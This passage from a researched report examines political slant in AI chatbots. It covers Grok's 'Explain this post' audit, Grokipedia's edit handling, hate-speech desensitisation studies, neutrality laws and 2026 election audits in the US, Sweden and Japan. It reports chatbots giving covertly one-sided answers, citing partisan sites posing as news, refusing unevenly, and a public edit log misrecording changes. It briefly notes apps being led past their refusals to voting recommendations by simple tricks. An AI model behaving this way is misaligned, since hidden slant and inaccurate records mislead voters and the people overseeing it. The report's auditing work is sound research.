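Grokipedia's slant can reach people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite an analysis that found AI answers had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. They had cited Wikipedia about 25 million times, or 70 times as often. Grokipedia is a small share of their sources, but someone who avoids Musk's products may still get its account of a politician from another company's chatbot.

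Correcting an article can also be difficult. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects, but it stopped processing them around 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting when DiResta and Robertson wrote about this in August. Grok had started processing them again by 30 September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

### One line in a prompt

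X also has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts Grok for background on the post. This gives the company a less visible way to influence readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled social networks and also tested the feature for slant on abortion.

They used 78 real posts, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They gave each post to Grok five times, using the prompt that xAI had published for the feature. Each reply contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether each claim favoured the pro-choice side, the pro-life side or neither.

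When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers measured the first difference as

support bias = share of pro-life claims for pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims for pro-choice posts.

After they adjusted for repeated claims about the same posts, the support bias was 0.24, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.38. Because each explanation has three claims, a pro-life post would get, on average, about 0.7 more supporting claims than a pro-choice post. Nobody could detect this from one explanation, and someone who read several might think the pro-life posts were better informed.

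The prompt had four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that most of the bias came from the instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to say what one thinks). Including this instruction raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it there was no clear bias towards either side.

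This slant doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual categories. It depended on an instruction, so it isn't purely latent, but the instruction didn't mention abortion or ask for a conservative answer. X may have wanted a pro-life slant, or it may not have known that the instruction would produce one. The model's training presumably determined which views it treated as "mainstream narratives" to challenge.

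The audit was limited to posts from 2016 on one subject, and the researchers recreated the feature through xAI's developer service instead of using the button on X. The pro-life posts may also have contained claims that were easier to support, but that wouldn't explain why most of the bias disappeared when the researchers removed one line.

xAI had promised to publish its prompts after the incident in May 2025, and the audit shows why that was useful. Anyone could read the line about mainstream narratives, but it took hundreds of test replies to find out how it affected answers about abortion.

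### Does exposure dull people's reactions?

The news reports describe what Grok posted, and the audit measured what Grok wrote about other people's posts. Neither measured whether readers came to see harmful views as more normal, for example by taking less offence at them. The closest evidence comes from research on hate speech and political news, not on chatbots.

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports three studies on whether people get used to hate speech. In a survey of 1,007 adults, those who encountered it more often were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. A survey of 682 adolescents found a similar pattern. These surveys can't show whether the exposure or the prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common.

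The third study, an experiment with 76 people, provides better evidence of cause and effect. People exposed to hate speech became less sensitive to it and less willing to have members of minorities close to them, according to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from ISRA, a society for research on aggression. But an experiment this small gives only a rough idea of the size of an effect.

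Hateful words may make people less sensitive to hate speech even when the speaker means no harm. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people heard gay people use homophobic slurs about themselves in the setting of a Pride event. Conservatives and moderates then found ordinary hate speech less offensive than people who had heard neutral recordings did, while liberals showed no clear change. If this also applies to text, a chatbot that often quotes slurs to explain or condemn them might make some users less sensitive to slurs.

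Other research suggests that exposure can make people respond more. In a survey that Alina Vianne Barr describes, people who saw uncivil, intolerant or threatening posts more often were also more likely to confront the people who posted them. They seemed to have become less sensitive only to uncivil posts. But people who argue with hateful users will see more hate as a result, so the survey doesn't show that exposure caused them to act.

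Grok's July posts could have made harmful views seem either more normal or less acceptable. Users who saw such posts every day might have stopped being shocked, but these lasted less than a day and led to widespread condemnation and an apology from xAI. This reaction may have reminded people that most others found the posts unacceptable. A biased explanation of a post about abortion provokes no such reaction, because hardly anyone notices the bias.

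### Readiness to say it in public

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested whether news about an election could make people more willing to express xenophobic views. They recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county, while Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell half the participants that Clinton had won locally and the other half that Trump had.

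They then offered each person $1 to authorise a donation to an organisation that campaigns for much less immigration. The donation cost participants nothing. To make clear what the organisation stood for, the researchers quoted its founder, who had written that European-American culture needed a European-American majority to survive. They told half the participants that their choice would remain anonymous and suggested to the other half that their neighbours might see it.

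| Information about the local result | Donated when the choice was private | Donated when others might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of others seeing their choice put off about a third of would-be donors among participants who read that Clinton had won, but none among those who read that Trump had won. Donation rates in private hardly differed between the two groups, which suggests that the news of Trump's win made people who were already hostile to immigrants more comfortable showing it, rather than making people more hostile.

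The news also changed what people thought their neighbours believed. Those who read that Trump had won estimated that 50.1% of local voters agreed with strongly anti-immigration statements, while those who read that Clinton had won estimated 42.6%. Both groups gave their estimates after deciding about the donation, so some people may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether people became more tolerant of others who expressed such views. They gave 1,830 Democrats $2 each to share with someone who had donated in the first experiment. The Democrats gave more to a public donor if they had read that Trump had won in the donor's area, probably because they thought the donor might just have been going along with the neighbours. If the donation was private, the local result made no clear difference.

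A chatbot could send a similar signal by describing a stigmatised view as common. Suppose someone asks what people in her town think about a planned mosque, and the answer makes a handful of hostile posts sound like general opinion. She might not change her mind, but a neighbour who already opposed Muslims might read the same answer and feel free to say so at the next public meeting. In experiments by Govers and colleagues, AI summaries changed how people saw a discussion, though the subject wasn't hate speech.

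An election result is a much stronger signal of public opinion than a few posts. *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society*, a preregistered experiment, found that the number of hateful comments people saw did not change what they thought the public believed. Participants may have assumed the commenters were unrepresentative. Readers might take an AI summary more seriously if they think it reflects everything people have written on a subject, or they might dismiss it as one company's product.

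None of these experiments on hate speech or public donations used text from an AI system. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, covers 55 studies of how exposure to hate affects people, all from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. These studies can't show that chatbots normalise harmful views, though the idea is plausible.

Researchers could adapt the donation experiment by giving randomly chosen people a chatbot that exaggerates how common a stigmatised view is, then comparing their private and public choices some weeks later. If only the public choices changed, the chatbot would have made the view more acceptable to express without persuading anyone to hold it.

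### The case for rules

The owner of a newspaper can choose its slant, and readers usually know roughly what it is. The case for stricter rules on AI tools is that users can't see most of the slant, and competition will do little to remove a bias nobody has noticed. A company can also add or remove an instruction like the one in "Explain this post" for all its users at once.

The main objection to a law requiring neutrality is that it usually lets the government decide what neutral means. The government could then call accurate criticism biased, or pressure a company to present the government's position as the balanced one. This may be more dangerous than a slant chosen by Grok's owner, which people can avoid by switching to another chatbot, because the law would apply to every chatbot in the country.

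The United States has a rule of this kind for chatbots the government buys. In July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order allows companies to be open about such judgements by disclosing, for example, a system prompt or test results.

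The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, although a company might prefer to sell everyone the same model. It also illustrates the objection to such rules, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. People may disagree about whether the order removes a bias or adds one, depending on whether they accept that description. A later president could keep the neutrality requirement but list different dogmas.

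### What European law covers

The European Union doesn't require AI tools to be politically neutral. Its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. They must also commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

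Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these duties would stop a platform from slanting users' posts or explanations of them. A slanted text may be both legal and true, and nobody has yet shown that such texts change votes or public debate in practice. They call for more evidence of cause and effect, which would be easier to gather if platforms had to let outsiders run experiments like the one on "Explain this post".

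The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they train and test them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a subtle political slant probably wouldn't count as such a risk. Parts of the Act already apply, although they describe it as not yet in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

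The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI intended to influence an election or the way people vote. A feature that explains posts has a different stated purpose, so it would probably fall outside this category even if it influenced voters. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

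Rules on disclosure seem easier to defend than rules on neutrality. A law could require companies to publish their system prompts, record any changes and let researchers test their tools, without defining what a balanced answer about abortion should contain. Officials would still have some discretion over what companies must disclose and who may test the tools, but much less than if they judged the answers themselves.

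Publishing a prompt wouldn't show what a model learned in training, and a company's records may be unreliable. After Grokipedia rewrote many of its articles in March 2026, DiResta and Robertson found that its public log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even though some of the changes were still in the articles. Researchers would need to save their own copies of a tool's answers over time to compare them before and after a change without relying on the company's log.

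## What chatbots told voters in 2026

Researchers collected large numbers of chatbot answers around the 2026 national elections in Japan, Sweden and the United States. Most of the experiments described so far used tools that researchers had deliberately biased, but these audits measured the slant of ordinary models. How much that slant matters depends partly on how often people bring up politics.

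### How often people discuss politics

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week shortly before the US midterm elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

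The shares of conversations about politics and elections rose as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, which get little publicity, than in other contests. A slant could have the most influence in these low-publicity contests, if voters respond as people did in the search experiments with unfamiliar candidates.

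At the October rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics or a social issue about once every two weeks, and an election about once every 20 weeks. A general lean in how a model writes about crime or taxes could therefore influence people in about 11 times as many conversations as a lean in what it writes about elections. In some of those conversations it would have little effect, because the figure for politics and social issues includes academic research and questions about government services.

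Claude's users may not be typical, and these figures count conversations rather than people, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults said they used AI for election information.

### Forcing a model to choose

Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the most widely reported test of 2026. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race. The counts in the table come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

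| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 66%. The higher figures reported in headlines, 97% for GPT and 92% for Grok, leave out refusals and answers that chose other candidates.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply picking the local favourite.

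But a forced choice can show which way a model leans without showing how far. Suppose one model rates the Democrat 51 out of 100 and the Republican 49 in every race, while another rates them 90 and 10. Both will name the Democrat every time, although the first would probably write much more balanced answers to ordinary questions.

The result also depends heavily on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. The ChatGPT and Grok apps also declined to answer the original question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later got the apps to make similar recommendations with simple tricks. Few voters would go to that trouble. Parikh is more concerned that the same lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter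 most in an election.

### What ChatGPT told its own users

To find out what people see in the app, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November, a browser extension sent the same kinds of questions through each person's own account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. ChatGPT answered each question twice with its memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off.

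Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers first measured how much two answers without memory differed. The difference between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this baseline.

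On average, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The SD here measures variation in the slant of answers, not in people's opinions, so the figure can't be compared with the persuasion effects in earlier sections. The shift is slightly less than 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale, as if about one answer in 12 had moved by a full point and the rest had stayed the same.

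The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They also found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. Someone who has often asked about hospital bills might get an answer that says more about healthcare. That could make the answer more useful to them, but also more favourable to a party that looks better on that subject.

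An AI judge may have its own political lean. When four LLMs rated Grokipedia and Wikipedia for neutrality, they applied very different standards. Using judges from two companies helps only if they don't share a lean. But the Princeton comparison is fairly safe from this problem because it measures the difference between answers with memory on and answers with memory off. If a judge rated every answer half a point too far to the right, the error would cancel out. The same error would remain in an estimate of ChatGPT's overall lean.

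The results are preliminary and come from people willing to install a research extension. Even with memory off, the model can often access a user's full name and general location, so the comparison may miss part of the effect of personalisation.

### When a neutral request isn't neutral

Most people who use AI for politics ask it for an essay, a speech or a social media post, rather than a verdict on a list of policies. A model that seems neutral on a questionnaire may still write one-sided text about migration or crime. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, tested such writing requests before Sweden's parliamentary election in September.

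The researchers combined 107 political proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks. Each request had three versions: one neutral, one asking for a text in favour of the proposal and one asking for a text against it. Six models answered every request in Swedish, which produced 148,302 responses, about 2,000 of them blank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts by whether they supported the proposal, opposed it or were balanced. For each model, the table shows the number of proposals for which at least half of the responses to neutral requests fell into one category.

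| Model | Only arguments in favour | Mostly in favour | Balanced | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini | 27 | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Mistral | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT | 2 | 5 | 77 | 0 |
| Grok | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The last column is suspicious because the proposals came from across the political spectrum, and a model with a consistent ideology should have opposed some of them. The wording of the requests is the likely reason. In the paper's translation, one "neutral" request was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would read as a request to argue for the euro.

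Two proposals on gender show the same problem. On a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour), the models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although people who want the first rarely want the second. These models' answers seem to have favoured whatever the request proposed.

Grok leaned conservative on both proposals, scoring −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second. Its answers also favored making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged about zero. The study therefore gives better evidence of a slant in Grok than in any of the other models.

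Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties could be due to chance. The method may also favour some parties. It gives a party ±1 if it agrees or disagrees with a proposal and ±2 if it agrees or disagrees completely, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 every time and appear closest to the party with the mildest answers.

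The grading needs checking too. The researchers had prepared 540 responses for two people to score, but the scoring was unfinished when they released the draft.

### What the companies' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. OpenAI's test asks about the same topics in wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI then checks whether the chatbot covers the topic one-sidedly, presents political opinions as its own, dismisses or inflames the user's view, or refuses without good reason. The test can therefore detect a chatbot that becomes partisan when a user does.

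Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and another to argue that the Republican approach is better. A model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the chatbot refuses one side more than the other.

This kind of test could miss the slant that the Swedish study found in Grok, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when the user doesn't choose a side. When asked to argue in favour, Grok did so 93% of the time, and when asked to argue against, 97%. Claude's rates were similar, at 91% and 99%.

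Broader tests have a different weakness, because they can combine bias with other failures in a single figure. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. Their answers on elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could also fail by citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how many answers leaned towards a party, or whether they leaned the same way.

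### Why five models recommended one party

OpenAI's test left out web search, but a chatbot's sources can give its answers a slant that didn't come from training. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied this during the campaign for Japan's Lower House election in February. They invented voters who differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a city. Most also had one political opinion, a left-wing or right-wing position on one of 12 issues. The researchers then asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of 11 parties to each voter, making 36,300 requests in total.

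Voters' opinions affected the recommendations far more than their backgrounds did. When a voter opposed amending the constitution, a model's chance of recommending the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, held equally left-wing positions on this and several other issues. A tool that treated parties with the same position alike would have divided its recommendations among all three.

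The slant toward the Communists appeared only when a voter gave a left-wing opinion. When voters stated no opinion, four of the five models recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time, and three recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases. No single voter could have noticed the slant, because the Communists really did share the opinion that voter gave. Over many voters, it could still move votes between parties that those people would have found equally acceptable.

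Miyazaki and Hall think the party's website is the main reason. It is completely open to AI tools, while many of Japan's large newspapers try to block them. The site also includes the party's own newspaper, which looks like an ordinary news site. When the researchers asked, models often labelled it as news. Party websites were the largest type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers but had the largest shifts towards the Communists. The party is also more than a century old, so the models' training data probably included more about it than about a newer rival such as Reiwa. Hiding the party's website from some of the searches would test the explanation better.

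Refusals were also politically uneven. GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party to 21% of voters with right-wing opinions and 16% of those with left-wing ones. It declined for nearly 38% of voters with right-wing opinions on foreign workers.

### Partisan sites that pose as local news

American campaigns and their allies publish websites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, collected 168 answers about the midterms from seven chatbots. It found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these partisan sites, and only one answer identified the site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard benefits if people think chatbots need its ratings.

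The public broadcaster NPR found a similar problem in ChatGPT when it investigated ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 articles were all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

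Neither figure measures the share of all election answers that are slanted, because NPR was investigating one network and a chatbot can cite a partisan site for something harmless, such as the date of a debate. But in the Michigan example, the site's material seems to have affected the order of the candidates, and a reader would have had to open the link and look around the site to find out why.

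Chatbots don't always choose worse sources than a search engine does. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search results, where a search failed if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. The chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results linked to them. Foreign propaganda may be easier to handle than a site like the *Beacon*, because many propaganda outlets are well known, while someone can set up a new site a few months before an election.

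### Do opposite slants cancel out?

Even if chatbots with opposite slants leave average opinion unchanged, they could divide people further, depending on who uses which tool.

Suppose half of a population is on the left and half on the right, the two halves' average opinions are 1 standard deviation (SD) apart, and a chatbot moves each person's opinion by 0.1 SD. The 0.1 SD figure is only for illustration.

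| How the tools lean | Average opinion | Gap between left and right | Overall spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean right | 0.1 SD further right | 1.0 SD | 1.00 SD |
| Half lean each way, and people choose at random | unchanged | 1.0 SD | 1.005 SD |
| Each person's tool leans towards their own side | unchanged | 1.2 SD | 1.05 SD |

In the second case, the slants nearly cancel out. In the third, a survey of average opinion would show no change even though the gap between left and right had grown by a fifth.

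People could bring about the third case themselves if conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose ChatGPT. The Princeton audit suggests it could also happen within a single product, because ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards each user's party. People may not resist this slant much, since users of the opinionated writing assistant in 2023 were less likely to notice its bias when they agreed with it.

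However, the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not whether anyone became more partisan after reading them. Its published results also don't show how far ChatGPT leans without memory. If its answers normally favour Democrats, a small shift toward each user's party would make them more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats. The gap between what the two groups read would be the same, but it would be misleading to say that ChatGPT gave Republicans answers with a Republican slant.

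The Swedish study didn't cover this kind of adaptation, because every request stood alone. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the researchers plan to study what happens when a chatbot knows a user's history.

Slants in different products would also have to match in size and reach to cancel out. If a right-leaning chatbot swayed each user as much as a left-leaning one but had a tenth as many users, it would offset only a tenth of the left-leaning chatbot's total effect.

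### Do all the models push the same way?

GPT and Grok agreed on American candidates in less than 10% of Convovo's races, and they also retrieved different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%.

In Sweden, the models had more in common. Bruinsma and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 107 proposals with those of the other five. The average correlation was between 0.77 and 0.82 for every model except Grok, at 0.63. Some of this similarity may come from the models' tendency to support whatever a request proposed, and some from having the same AI judge, so it doesn't prove that the models have the same political leanings.

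The Japanese study provides the best evidence that models from different companies push voters in the same direction. Models from three companies favoured the same party among several with similar positions, and so did four newer models that the researchers tested in March, including Claude Opus 4.6. Grok was the most likely to recommend the Communists to left-wing voters, although it favoured Republicans in the United States. A model's lean in one country is therefore a poor guide to its lean in another.

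Shared sources could produce this kind of agreement even between companies with very different politics. If newspapers block AI tools while parties keep their own websites open, every chatbot that searches the web will have more partisan material to draw on. But companies can choose which of the sources they find to use. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited.
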